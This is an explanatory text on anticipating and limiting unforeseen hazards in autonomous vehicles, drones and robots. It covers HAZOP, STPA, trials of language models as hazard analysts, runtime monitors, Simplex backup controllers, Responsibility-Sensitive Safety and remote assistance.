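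Defenders of the method can reply that engineers can add variables, and that searches are very good at using them to find failures. Suppose that the simulator for a pavement robot includes how visible a glass pane is, and that one pane in five is clean enough for the sensors to miss. A crash through clean glass would then carry a penalty of only 1.6 points, the negative natural logarithm of 1/5, and would probably be among the first failures the adversary found. The search could also find combinations of glass, low sun and a crowded pavement that no engineer had thought to test.

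The studies that the carmaker's practitioners assessed included one that put a specially designed pattern on a simulated pedestrian's T-shirt to provoke unsafe driving. They considered it highly relevant because they had already seen the colour of people's clothing cause perception software to miss them partly or completely. The six numbers that described each pedestrian at the crossing did not include clothing, so searching over them could not have revealed this problem.

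Learned models let a search vary more, but they have the same kind of limits. The network that Lu and colleagues trained on crashes represents each dangerous encounter by seven numbers, all of them positions, directions or speeds. The realism penalty that Guo and colleagues use adds another limit, because Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite if the adversarial traffic includes anything to which the ordinary traffic model gives zero probability. The penalty therefore removes unprecedented scenarios along with absurd ones, and lowering λ does not help with an object that the model cannot represent. Someone has to think of the missing variable first, which is the purpose of structured hazard analysis.

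## The view that missed scenarios can be reasoned out: structured hazard analysis

Structured hazard analysis is a family of methods for thinking of dangerous situations before they happen. A team describes how a system should work, then works through a fixed list of questions about how each part could go wrong. The team needs neither a simulator nor a record of failures, so it can start while the design exists only on paper. It can also use the results to choose new things to vary in a simulator. Chandra Shekar and Arab used a language model to turn written hazard descriptions into simulator code, and in a trial of 200 scenarios 94.2 per cent of the code compiled without errors.

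### Accidents in which nothing breaks

A car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers parked on the state's ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the devices, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks could clear the decks. Leveson and Thomas use this story in the *STPA Handbook* (2018) to argue that many accidents come from interactions between parts that all work as specified.

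Their account of NASA's Mars Polar Lander has the same pattern. The software used sensors on the lander's legs to detect touchdown and shut down the descent engines. Engineers expected the legs to produce false touchdown signals as they unfolded, but nobody had put this into the software requirements. The programmers had started the software early to spread the load on the processor, so it picked up the false signals and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

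Older methods of hazard analysis concentrate on failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the consequences upwards. In fault tree analysis (FTA), they start from an accident and work down to the combinations of events that could cause it. Leveson and Thomas object that both methods assume components behave the same way alone as they do together. A careful analyst could still put a false touchdown signal into a fault tree, but the method would give little help in thinking of it.

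### Guide words

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. A team takes one part of the design at a time, states what it should do, and combines that intention with each of a short list of guide words to describe possible deviations. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and which safeguards exist.

Suppose a security drone patrols a railway line and has to return to its dock when its battery runs low. It is meant to climb to 40 metres, fly to the dock and land on the pad.

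| Guide word | Deviation | A question for the team |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | The drone does not climb | Do power lines cross the route? |
| More | It climbs above 40 metres | Do helicopters use that airspace? |
| Less | It climbs to only 20 metres | Does the map show a crane that arrived this week? |
| Part of | It reaches the dock but does not land | How long can it hover if the dock's lid sticks? |
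| Reverse | It flies away from the dock | Could the stored position of the dock be wrong? |
| Early | It descends before it reaches the pad | Who might be underneath? |
| Late | It sets off late | Can it still get home? |

Analysts can ask whether the drone might fly the wrong way without first having a reason to suspect it. However, Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, describe the method as highly labour-intensive. A design with 50 such intentions produces 350 deviations. Al-Shareefy and colleagues add that the method suits clear, direct interactions better than other kinds. For example, the meaning of "more" is less obvious for a pilot's trust in a warning system than for the pressure in a pipe.

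### STPA in four steps

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson has been developing since 2004, treats safety as a control problem. A controller is any person or machine that gives commands. It chooses them using a model of the situation, which it updates from feedback. A command can be dangerous because that model is wrong, even if the controller works perfectly. Thomas (2024) explains the lander's shutdown this way, saying that the computer disabled the thrusters in mid-air because its model wrongly indicated that the spacecraft had landed.

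To apply STPA to the drone's return command, the team first decides which losses to prevent, such as injury to a person or a collision with a train. It also names the hazards that could lead to them, such as a drone flying without enough charge to land safely.

The second step is to draw the control structure. The drone's flight computer commands the motors and receives readings of battery charge and position. A human supervisor can override the computer, and the dock reports whether its lid is open.

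In the third step, the team asks how each command could be unsafe. STPA has four standard types of unsafe control action:

| Type | Example for the return command |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The computer never orders a return, and the battery runs out |
| It gives the command when doing so is dangerous | The direct route home crosses the path of a rescue helicopter |
| It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order | The drone turns for home before climbing above the power lines |
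| It stops the command too soon or continues it too long | The drone continues its descent after someone steps onto the pad |

The fourth step is to work out why each of these might happen. Suppose the computer orders a return when half the charge is gone. The battery lasts 20 minutes and the drone flies at 15 metres per second through the air. With a tailwind of 5 metres per second, it is 12 kilometres away after 10 minutes. Against the same wind it would need 20 minutes to get home, but it has only 10 minutes of charge left and comes down 6 kilometres short. The battery, motors and computer have all worked as specified, but the computer's model contained no wind. The team can now write a safety constraint requiring the computer to order the return while the drone still has enough charge, with a margin, to get home in the measured wind.

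The team also looks for cases where the controller gives a safe command but something, such as a stuck dock lid, prevents it from working. New analysts may have trouble with this step. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal structure for the scenarios so that reviewers can look for gaps.

Companies have used STPA on full-scale projects. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) reports that an analysis of an automated vehicle at the German supplier Continental identified 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the robotaxi company says that STPA may be better than traditional methods at finding dangerous interactions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot study at Google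 in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least four major incidents. They linked the defects to the incidents with hindsight, which is easier than finding the defects in advance.

In the related functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), analysts describe how much each activity varies from day to day and look for variations that could reinforce one another. A slightly old battery, a moderate headwind and a slow dock lid might each be acceptable alone, but together they could bring the drone down.

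### Appreciation, influence and control

Al-Shareefy and colleagues argue that STPA may overlook interactions with users or surroundings that lie outside any control loop. Their own method starts from a list of relations. Each has a source, an action and a "sink", which is whatever the source acts on. The relation can be of three types:

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The source directly causes a change in the sink | A drone's guidance system sets priorities for the flight controller |
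| Influence | The source acts through something else, with less certainty | The guidance system affects the propulsion through the flight controller |
| Appreciation | The source has to allow for something it cannot change | The flight controller allows for the wind |

The effect on the sink can be supportive, obstructive or neutral. The architect then deliberately changes the description and tries to think of a situation that would make the new version true. Al-Shareefy and colleagues illustrate the four possible shifts with a system that advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft:

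| Shift | Original relation | Changed relation | Scenario it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the type | The system influences the pilot | The system controls the pilot | A pilot under stress follows every instruction, including bad ones |
| Reverse the direction | The weather influences the system | The aircraft influences the weather | A bug or cyberattack on board alters the weather data |
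| Change the effect | The system supports the pilot | It obstructs the pilot, or does neither | It forbids so many manoeuvres near a busy airport that it delays landings, or it enters a diagnostic mode in flight and stops giving warnings |
| Change all of them | The system influences the pilot | The pilot controls the system | An attacker uses the pilot's access to change the system's settings |

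With three types, two directions and three effects, any relation has 18 possible versions, 17 of which the architect did not intend. The method requires four of these, which keeps the work manageable but leaves most alternatives unexamined.

The case study is a drone called Eagle, which patrols a railway line from a docking station. An earlier analysis suggested that local people might shine lasers at its camera, so the architects wrote a requirement that the camera turn away from any laser it detects and then return to its original position. Al-Shareefy and colleagues divide this requirement into five interactions. They classify one of these, the camera's detection of the laser, as appreciation because the camera can register the laser but cannot change it.

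They then change the type from appreciation to control, which requires a new verb because detecting a beam does not control it. They choose "reflect" and suggest that a camera could reflect a laser if its lens had a reflective coating. In the resulting scenario, the camera turns and redirects the beam, as if it had been built to do so.

Al-Shareefy and colleagues present this partly as a way for the drone to defend itself, but do not say where the reflected beam would go. An architect should find out, because the requirement makes the camera turn while the laser is shining on it, and a turning reflective lens could sweep the beam across a train driver's eyes.

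The example shows that the method can lead to an idea that is not obvious, but there is little other evidence for it. The one case study works through only the first shift. It covers the reversed version in a single sentence, with the laser "detecting" the camera, meaning that attackers adapt to the drone's defences. Nobody analysed the same drone with HAZOP or STPA, or measured how many real surprises the shifts would catch and how many useless scenarios they would generate. Al-Shareefy and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on an accurate model of the interactions and that the number of scenarios could become a problem.

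### Comparing the methods

Few controlled studies have compared hazard analysis methods. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, trained 21 students in three methods and divided them into groups of seven. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The researchers counted the software safety requirements the groups derived.

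| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3 per cent | 70 per cent | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6 per cent | 60 per cent | 94 minutes |
| FTA | 23.1 per cent | 30 per cent | 88 minutes |

STPA did best but took longest, and it yielded only about 10 per cent more requirements per hour than FMEA. The classification of types drew partly on Leveson's own list of control flaws, which may have favoured her method. The shares in the first column add up to 100 per cent, so they measure only each method's contribution to the combined output. They don't include the hazards that all three methods missed, and the number of those matters most for Black Swans.

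### Language models as analysts

Because these methods are systematic and slow, engineers have tried giving the work to language models. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT for an STPA of automatic emergency braking and found it unreliable without human help, though it could outperform experts in a carefully designed process. Several trials in 2025 and 2026 tested how much of the analysis models can do on their own.

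*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o, on a diagram of a chemical plant's pipes and instruments. The models' worksheets scored above 86 per cent for similarity to an expert's, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) tested ChatGPT and Gemini on STPA and FRAM. Used alone, both failed to apply systems thinking, the main purpose of those methods.

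Better reference material can help. In *Proactive safety reasoning in human-robot collaboration in disassembly*, GPT-4.1 scored 92 for hazard recall when it could search documents and a structured database. However, recall measures agreement with a list of hazards that someone has already compiled.

The largest of these tests, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used 3,000 records from the car industry. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, had to describe what could happen if a car accelerated without a command, and then classify the risk. The classification depends on how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how easily the driver could avoid it. The best score was 0.261 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common risk classes equal weight. A simple rule-based program scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. When asked to write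 out their reasoning, the models misclassified 41.0 per cent of safety-critical cases as needing no special safety requirements, up from 14.9 per cent.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models are better at describing hazards than at classifying risk, which is true of some parts of the description. The models named the people at risk almost perfectly, but the best score for matching the expert's chain of events was only 0.20 out of 1. The models often left out details such as a bend or a slippery road. The marking may have been too harsh, since in one published example the expert's answer has the car going downhill, which the printed summary of the scenario doesn't mention.

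Software can at least stop a model from skipping questions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool that creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. The quality of the answers still depends on the model. When the tool analysed its own design, a strong pair of models recovered 18 of the tool's 21 operating principles and a weaker pair recovered 12, as measured by matching text patterns.

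Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that engineers who read a model's draft will spend most of their time checking what the model found and too little looking for what it missed. If engineers working alone find 60 per cent of the hazards and a model independently finds 40 per cent, together they find 1 − (0.4 × 0.6) = 76 per cent. If the engineers find only 30 per cent themselves after reading the draft, the total falls to 1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 58 per cent, slightly less than the 60 per cent they would have found without the model.

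Siddique recommends that engineers complete their own analysis before seeing the model's. The effect of seeing the model's analysis first is unknown in safety work, and Siddique's figures are estimates. The best evidence cited is a field experiment with 758 consultants, whose performance fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI on tasks beyond its abilities. The risk matters for tools such as the one in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026), where experts review every output, because such reviews are less likely to reveal missing hazards than to remove false ones.

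### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 sets out what designers should do about the scenarios they have not found. The standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise because the specification leaves something out or the technology does not perform well enough. It includes foreseeable misuse and remote assistance, but excludes component faults, cyberattacks and deliberate abuse. The standard divides scenarios into four areas:

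| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Designers try to move scenarios out of area 3 by discovering them, and out of area 2 by changing the design or restricting where the vehicle operates. Hazard analysis helps with discovery, and ISO's 2021 draft includes an annex on applying STPA to automated vehicles.

For area 3, ISO requires validation results and an evaluation of the remaining risk. Designers cannot list scenarios they do not know, so they need indirect evidence, such as how often varied test driving reveals a new hazard. If a car covers a million miles without meeting one, the 3/n rule for test miles gives an upper limit of three new hazardous scenarios per million miles, with 95 per cent confidence. The limit applies only to driving like that in the test and does not cover the severity of the next new hazard.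 The standard also covers monitoring after release, when some of the remaining scenarios will appear.

Experts at a 2024 seminar had doubts about how well this works for machine learning systems. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found the standard "notoriously ambiguous" for assessing such systems. They also considered it a critical problem that companies specify operational design domains poorly and inconsistently. Without a clear domain, designers cannot say which unknown scenarios they are responsible for.

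### Watching the assumptions

Assumption-based planning, which researchers at RAND developed for the US Army, offers a way to monitor what an analysis has taken for granted. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and pick out those whose failure would force them to change it. They ask how each could fail and choose a warning sign that would show this in time. They can then act to keep the assumption true, or prepare for its failure. For the railway drone, part of the list might look like this:

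| Assumption | How it could fail | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Half the charge is enough to get home | Wind, cold or an ageing battery | A drone lands with less than 20 per cent of its charge |
| The dock stays where it is | A maintenance crew moves it | Drones make larger corrections as they land |
| Nobody stands on the pad | Track workers use it as a seat | The drone abandons more than one landing a month |

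Amyotte, Margeson and colleagues argue in *There is no such thing as a black swan process incident* that catastrophes in the process industries always give warning. Before a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in 2012, for example, similar corrosion incidents had occurred at other refineries. Someone has to be responsible for looking out for such signs, and the paper recommends that companies survey them, build them into routine management and check at the next audit whether the system works.

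The claim that warning signs always precede a disaster is too strong. Investigators look for warning signs after a disaster and seldom count similar signs that were not followed by one. Amyotte and colleagues themselves ask whether people can recognise the signs only afterwards. Some failures also give no useful sign. For example, a robot that does not detect a glass pane never records a near miss with it.

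### The limits of what a team can imagine

The main objection to all these methods is that a team can only imagine what it already partly knows. "Reflect" led to a scenario because someone knew that lenses can have reflective coatings. STPA doesn't prompt questions about a controller that nobody has drawn. The four shifts would have led to the man who lifted the tape for the delivery robot in Los Angeles only if the architect had already listed bystanders. Siddique adds that no one can verify before deployment that an analysis has found every hazard.

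Defenders of structured hazard analysis can answer that partly known dangers are worth finding. In Aven's terms, many surprises are unknown knowns or events that someone dismissed, and structured questions can bring the relevant knowledge together. A team can also broaden its knowledge by choosing its members carefully. Siddique distinguishes knowledge of the technology, safety standards, past operations and the place of use from the judgement needed to weigh risks, and notes that no one safety professional is strongest in all of them. For a pavement robot, a remote operator or a police officer might contribute more than another software engineer.

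Some precautions also work against causes that nobody has imagined. A low charge on landing would alert the drone's operators to a problem whether the cause was wind, a worn battery or something they had never considered. A rule that the lander must check its altitude before shutting down its engines would guard against false touchdown signals from any source, provided the altitude reading was correct. The team can write such a rule without foreseeing the cause, but it has to recognise the dangerous outcome, so it will have no reason to write one for a kind of loss it has overlooked.

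## The view that surprise is certain: designing to limit the damage

People who take this view expect every design model to miss something serious. They would spend less effort on predicting severe events and more on reducing the loss when one comes, because an architect can limit the harm even from an event that nobody on the design team has thought of.

### Judging exposure instead of probability

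Taleb (2008), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, classifies decisions by whether the size of an event matters or only whether it happens, and by whether the randomness has thin or heavy tails. He argues that statistics fails when size matters and the tails are heavy, and that nobody should then rely on estimated probabilities. He proposes capping the possible loss, which he calls "clipping tails", so that ordinary statistics works again. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* describes insulation from harm as "vastly more effective" than trying to work out random events in detail.

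People often know what would hurt them without knowing how likely it is. In Taleb's example, a person can refuse to drink water without evidence that it is poisonous. By the same reasoning, anyone who wants to release a machine needs evidence that it is safe, not just a lack of evidence that it is dangerous. His data come from economics and finance, where a single day can have more effect than decades. The harm from a single car crash is limited, so the argument applies more strongly to a fault that could affect a whole fleet.

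Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, turn the advice into a test that needs no probabilities. The analyst calculates the harm at the expected value of some quantity, then at equal distances above and below it. If the average harm at the two outer values is greater than the harm at the expected value, the design is fragile, because errors in estimating the quantity hurt more than they help.

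Suppose a designer expects a robotaxi's sensors to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing at 27 metres. The car takes half a second to react, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

| Pedestrian detected at | Car travelling at 15 metres per second | Car travelling at 10 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| 37 metres | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 27 metres | Stops with less than a metre to spare | Stops in time |
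| 17 metres | Hits the pedestrian at 10.5 metres per second | Stops in time |

The faster car gains nothing if its sensor range is 10 metres longer than expected, but it hits the pedestrian at about 24 miles per hour if the range is 10 metres shorter. The result is the same whether fog, a dirty lens or an unusual coat shortened the range. The test still requires imagination, because somebody has to choose detection distance as the quantity to vary.

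### Resilience engineering

Resilience engineers study how organisations cope with events outside their plans. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) calls a system brittle if its performance collapses when events push it past its limits. The opposite is graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch beyond those limits by finding new resources or changing priorities, as an emergency department does after a mass-casualty event.

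Woods proposes measuring the risk of saturation by comparing a system's remaining capacity with what it will need. Suppose ten remote assistants each take two minutes per request, so together they can handle 300 an hour. At 200 requests an hour they have a third of their capacity in reserve, but at 290 they have almost none, and a small disturbance can start a queue that keeps growing.

He describes three ways systems break down. They may run out of responses as problems spread, their parts may work at cross-purposes, or they may keep using an old approach after conditions have changed. Some operators of large computer systems prepare by accepting small failures, even at busy times, and then studying how staff recovered. The next failure will probably be different, but staff can use the same skills to respond to it.

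Erik Hollnagel, another founder of the field, calls a related approach Safety-II. According to a white paper from NHS England (2015), Safety-II aims to make as many things as possible go right, and it treats people as the source of a system's flexibility. This approach is awkward to apply to autonomous vehicles, because removing the driver also removes the person who used to improvise. The architect has to replace that ability or reduce the need for it.

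### Limits on speed, mass and area

A moving machine's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 2,000-kilogram car at 13 metres per second carries 169,000 joules, while a 50-kilogram delivery robot at 2 metres per second carries 100 joules. This energy is the same whatever causes a crash, and halving the car's speed cuts its energy to a quarter.

*Strategies for Managing the Consequences of Black Swan Events* (Nafday, 2009) collects similar measures from civil engineering. Valves divide a pipeline into segments so that one break spills only part of the oil, and some nuclear reactors use gravity to deliver cooling water in conditions where pumps would fail. During the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, drifting ships struck wharves with far more force than the designers had allowed for, but the wharves had enough spare strength to survive.

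Nafday's best example is the port of Port Blair, in India's Andaman Islands. Under its manual, ships had to leave as soon as anyone felt strong shaking. After the 2004 earthquake, staff cut the mooring lines of 20 vessels and sent them out without knowing that a tsunami was coming. The first wave arrived 50 minutes later, and nobody died.

Limiting where a machine operates reduces the variety of situations it meets, but something has to enforce the limits. A human pilot can decline to fly into a storm. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a driverless vehicle must enforce such limits itself, and must also respond safely when a sudden change puts it outside its operational design domain, which requires it to notice the change.

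### Monitors that detect unfamiliar input

A runtime monitor checks a system while it operates and rejects input or output that looks wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a neural network that locates the runway in simulated images from a landing aircraft. The first checked whether the aircraft was within the approach path the system was meant for. The second compared each image's brightness and three other simple properties with those of the training images. The third looked for values inside the network that were unlike those from earlier correct detections.

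| Share of the 2,212 test images | No monitor | All three monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that got through | 20.2 per cent | 10.5 per cent |
| Correct results wrongly rejected | none | 31.1 per cent |

The monitors missed just over half the errors and rejected nearly two in five correct results. Among the images they accepted, the error rate was still about 17.7 per cent, so a result that passed all three monitors was only slightly more likely to be correct than an unchecked one.

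Performance also depended on what was wrong with the image. With moderate random noise, the monitor of image properties rejected every picture, including the 40 per cent that the network would have got right. With a moderate blur like that of frosted glass, it missed about 85 per cent of the network's errors. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories, so more advanced ones should do better, but they conclude that monitors still reject too many images for safety-critical use.

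A second experiment suggests why unfamiliarity is a poor predictor of failure. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, began with a network that found 64.3 per cent of the people in a set of ordinary photographs. When they used standard detectors of unfamiliar input to decide which photographs to accept, the figure rose only to about 65 per cent. The network missed people in familiar scenes, for example because they were small or partly hidden.

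The paper's own monitor learned from examples of the detector's misses and compared the detector's internal values with those of a large general-purpose vision model. It raised the figure to 84.5 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. On cartoons, sketches, bad weather and other new kinds of image, the average was only 34.2 per cent, against 29.1 per cent without a monitor. The paper's conclusion reports 85 per cent for both familiar and new kinds of image, which contradicts its own results. The monitor was much better at catching ordinary mistakes than the unfamiliar cases that matter most here.

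Some engineers now use vision-language models, which can describe a scene in words, to look for situations that make no sense. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a ship's monitor that caught every anomaly in a small test with about 4 per cent false alarms, but the anomalies were artificial. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Runwal, Gajare and colleagues adapted a model for cars. It takes about half a second per check, during which a car moving at 13 metres per second travels 6.5 metres. When compressed by one method to save computing power, the model caught only 10.6 per cent of hazards.

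*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses the models' overconfidence by letting the user set the largest acceptable share of missed unsafe manoeuvres. The monitor then adjusts its threshold using past examples. Such guarantees depend on new situations resembling those examples, and an architect who expects surprises cannot assume that they will.

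### A simple controller that takes over

The Simplex architecture limits what a complex controller can do when it goes wrong. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one controls the system. The safe controller can leave the task unfinished. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, it only has to keep the system safe or return it to safety, which makes it small enough to verify.

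One such system, Auto GCAS, prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. The designers do not need to know whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or misreading an instrument.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) identifies the switching rule as the hard part. Its monitor calculates every position the car could reach in the near future and hands over to the safe controller if any of them overlaps an obstacle or a position another car could reach. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 10 metres per second, its backup can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks twice a second. Braking takes 12.5 metres and the drone may cover 5 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch if a check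 finds the drone within 17.5 metres of the wall. If a tailwind halves the deceleration, the drone can still hit the wall at about 7 metres per second.

The guarantee therefore covers surprises inside the complex controller better than surprises in the world. DNV warns that a safe region calculated from a simplified model can contain hidden pockets of failure. A backup that uses the same sensors as the main controller will miss the same pane of glass.

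### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Engineers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. It consists of formal rules for keeping a safe distance, yielding and driving cautiously where the view is blocked. Software can check every manoeuvre that a learned planner suggests against these rules. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

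d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and u that of the front car. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it might accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest that the front car will brake.

Take two cars at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car travels 10.4 metres before it starts to brake and 57.8 metres while braking, and the front car needs 25 metres to stop. The minimum gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. Changing one assumption at a time gives these gaps:

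| What happens instead | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| The front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared | 48 metres |
| The rear car can brake at only 3 | 62 metres |
| The front car hits a fallen tree and stops at once | 68 metres |

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) guarantees that road users will not collide if they all follow its rules and stay within its assumed limits. These include limits on how sharply a neighbouring car might swerve and how fast a hidden pedestrian might run out. A car that follows the rules can still crash if others don't, although the rules would not define it as being to blame. The proof also assumes that the car measures other road users correctly.

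This makes RSS much more useful against strange decisions by the car's own software than against strange behaviour by others. Chen and colleagues found heavy tails in driving behaviour, which suggests that drivers will sometimes exceed any comfortable limit. An architect can choose more extreme values, but the car must then keep a longer gap.

### The minimal risk condition

A backup controller needs a safe state to aim for. In road vehicles this is the minimal risk condition, usually a stop. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, allows the form of this condition to vary with the failure and the circumstances. At level 4 the driving system must reach the condition by itself, while at level 3 a human driver has to be ready to take over.

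Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, argued in an article for Stanford CIS (2022), Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, that the definition needs a floor. He separates the state that a particular system can attain from the state that people should expect, given the road and the rest of the vehicle. Unless one of those prevents it, the vehicle should stop outside an active traffic lane. He gives three examples of a level 4 car that stops in its lane:

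| Cause | Could a working driving system do better? | Has the driving system failed? |
|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | No | No |
| A blizzard blocks a narrow road | No | No |
| A collision with a deer destroys key sensors | Yes, it could reach the shoulder | Yes |

Smith argues that without the floor, the definition is circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever the system can manage, then a car that can only stop in its lane always achieves it and counts as level 4. A manufacturer could therefore meet the standard by building a worse fallback. Smith concedes that the driving system is hard to separate from the rest of the vehicle, since a brake actuator could belong to either, but J3016 already has to make that distinction elsewhere.

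Pulling onto the shoulder is a suitable fallback for cars. A drone or a planetary lander doesn't have that option, so its designer needs to decide in advance where it can come down.

### Remote assistance and its four conditions

Once a robotaxi has stopped, a person usually has to help it start again. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, regards this help as essential. In Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, he criticises companies that describe their remote staff as giving mere hints with no part in safety. He argued in 2026, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, that rare situations are too numerous to train for, and that remote assistance can fill the gap only if it meets four conditions:

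1. The vehicle knows when to ask for help.
2. The assistant understands the situation, including what led up to it.
3. The assistant has enough time and control to resolve it.
4. Dangerous mistakes by assistants are rare enough, since the vehicle often cannot detect them.

The pavement robot incidents violated three of these conditions. Serve's robot in Chicago did not detect that it needed help, Coco's operator misjudged the scene, and Serve's operator in Los Angeles had time to decide but made the wrong decision.

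The first condition is the hardest to meet, because learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations and, as the monitoring experiments show, software detects this poorly. The third depends on how quickly a remote assistant understands the scene, as well as on the connection. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven American companies, gives average one-way delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene. A car travelling at 13 metres per second covers about 4 metres in 300 milliseconds, but 260 metres in 20 seconds. Remote assistance is therefore a safeguard only for a vehicle that can wait safely. It also needs spare staff, which Waymo's fleet lacked during a power cut in San Francisco.

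All seven companies told the senator's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But the report cites a National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the Waymo incorrect information. None of the companies would disclose how often its staff intervene, so outsiders cannot judge how much the vehicles rely on them.

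### UL 4600 and testing assumptions on the road

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, brings these safeguards together by requiring a safety case, which Koopman and Widen describe as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The standard covers the risk of the whole system, including property damage and harm to animals as well as human injury, whereas carmakers have traditionally dealt with hazards one at a time.

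A company that writes its own safety case has considerable freedom to decide what "safe" means. Its assumptions may also turn out to be false, so the standard calls for safety performance indicators. Each indicator attaches a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

For example, a company might claim that its cars detect pedestrians too late at fewer than 1 in 100,000 crossings. In a week with 200,000 crossings, it should then see at most about two late detections. If it sees ten, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because chance alone would produce that many in only about 1 week in 20,000. Counting injuries might take months to reveal the same fault.

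Using an indicator is more demanding than collecting near misses, because the company has to say beforehand which result would prove it wrong. In Ord and colleagues' terms, it shortens the time a company relies on an unsound argument. But an indicator, like a log of near misses, cannot include what the vehicle fails to detect unless another sensor or a person reports it.

### When stopping is the hazard

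Suppose a robotaxi turns into a narrow street where firefighters have laid hoses across the road. Its monitor detects an unfamiliar scene, the backup controller stops the car, and the software requests remote assistance. While an assistant takes a minute to study the camera feeds, a second fire engine arrives behind the car and cannot pass.

Every safeguard worked as its designer intended. The car hit nobody, signalled that it was unsure and waited for a human. But its designers modelled a collision as the loss to prevent and left out the people who needed the road. By Woods's account, this is working at cross-purposes, in which each party does its own job and makes another's harder.

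Koopman and Widen write that San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and that the fire department later raised the count to 74. No case definitively led to an injury, but crews had to attend to a vehicle instead of the emergency, and any delay could have been fatal.

Smith's floor would help if the robotaxi could reach a side street, but a rule to leave the lane can also be dangerous. Koopman and Widen describe a case in which staying still would have been safer. A robotaxi braked but struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the person, and then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian underneath.

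No single action is safe in both cases. An architect can at least add "blocks someone who urgently needs to pass" to the list of losses, give firefighters a way to move the car themselves, and require the software to account for everyone nearby before it moves after a collision. These measures came from studying past failures, so they give only limited support to the idea of preparing for events that nobody has foreseen.

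### The costs of caution and the missing stopping rule

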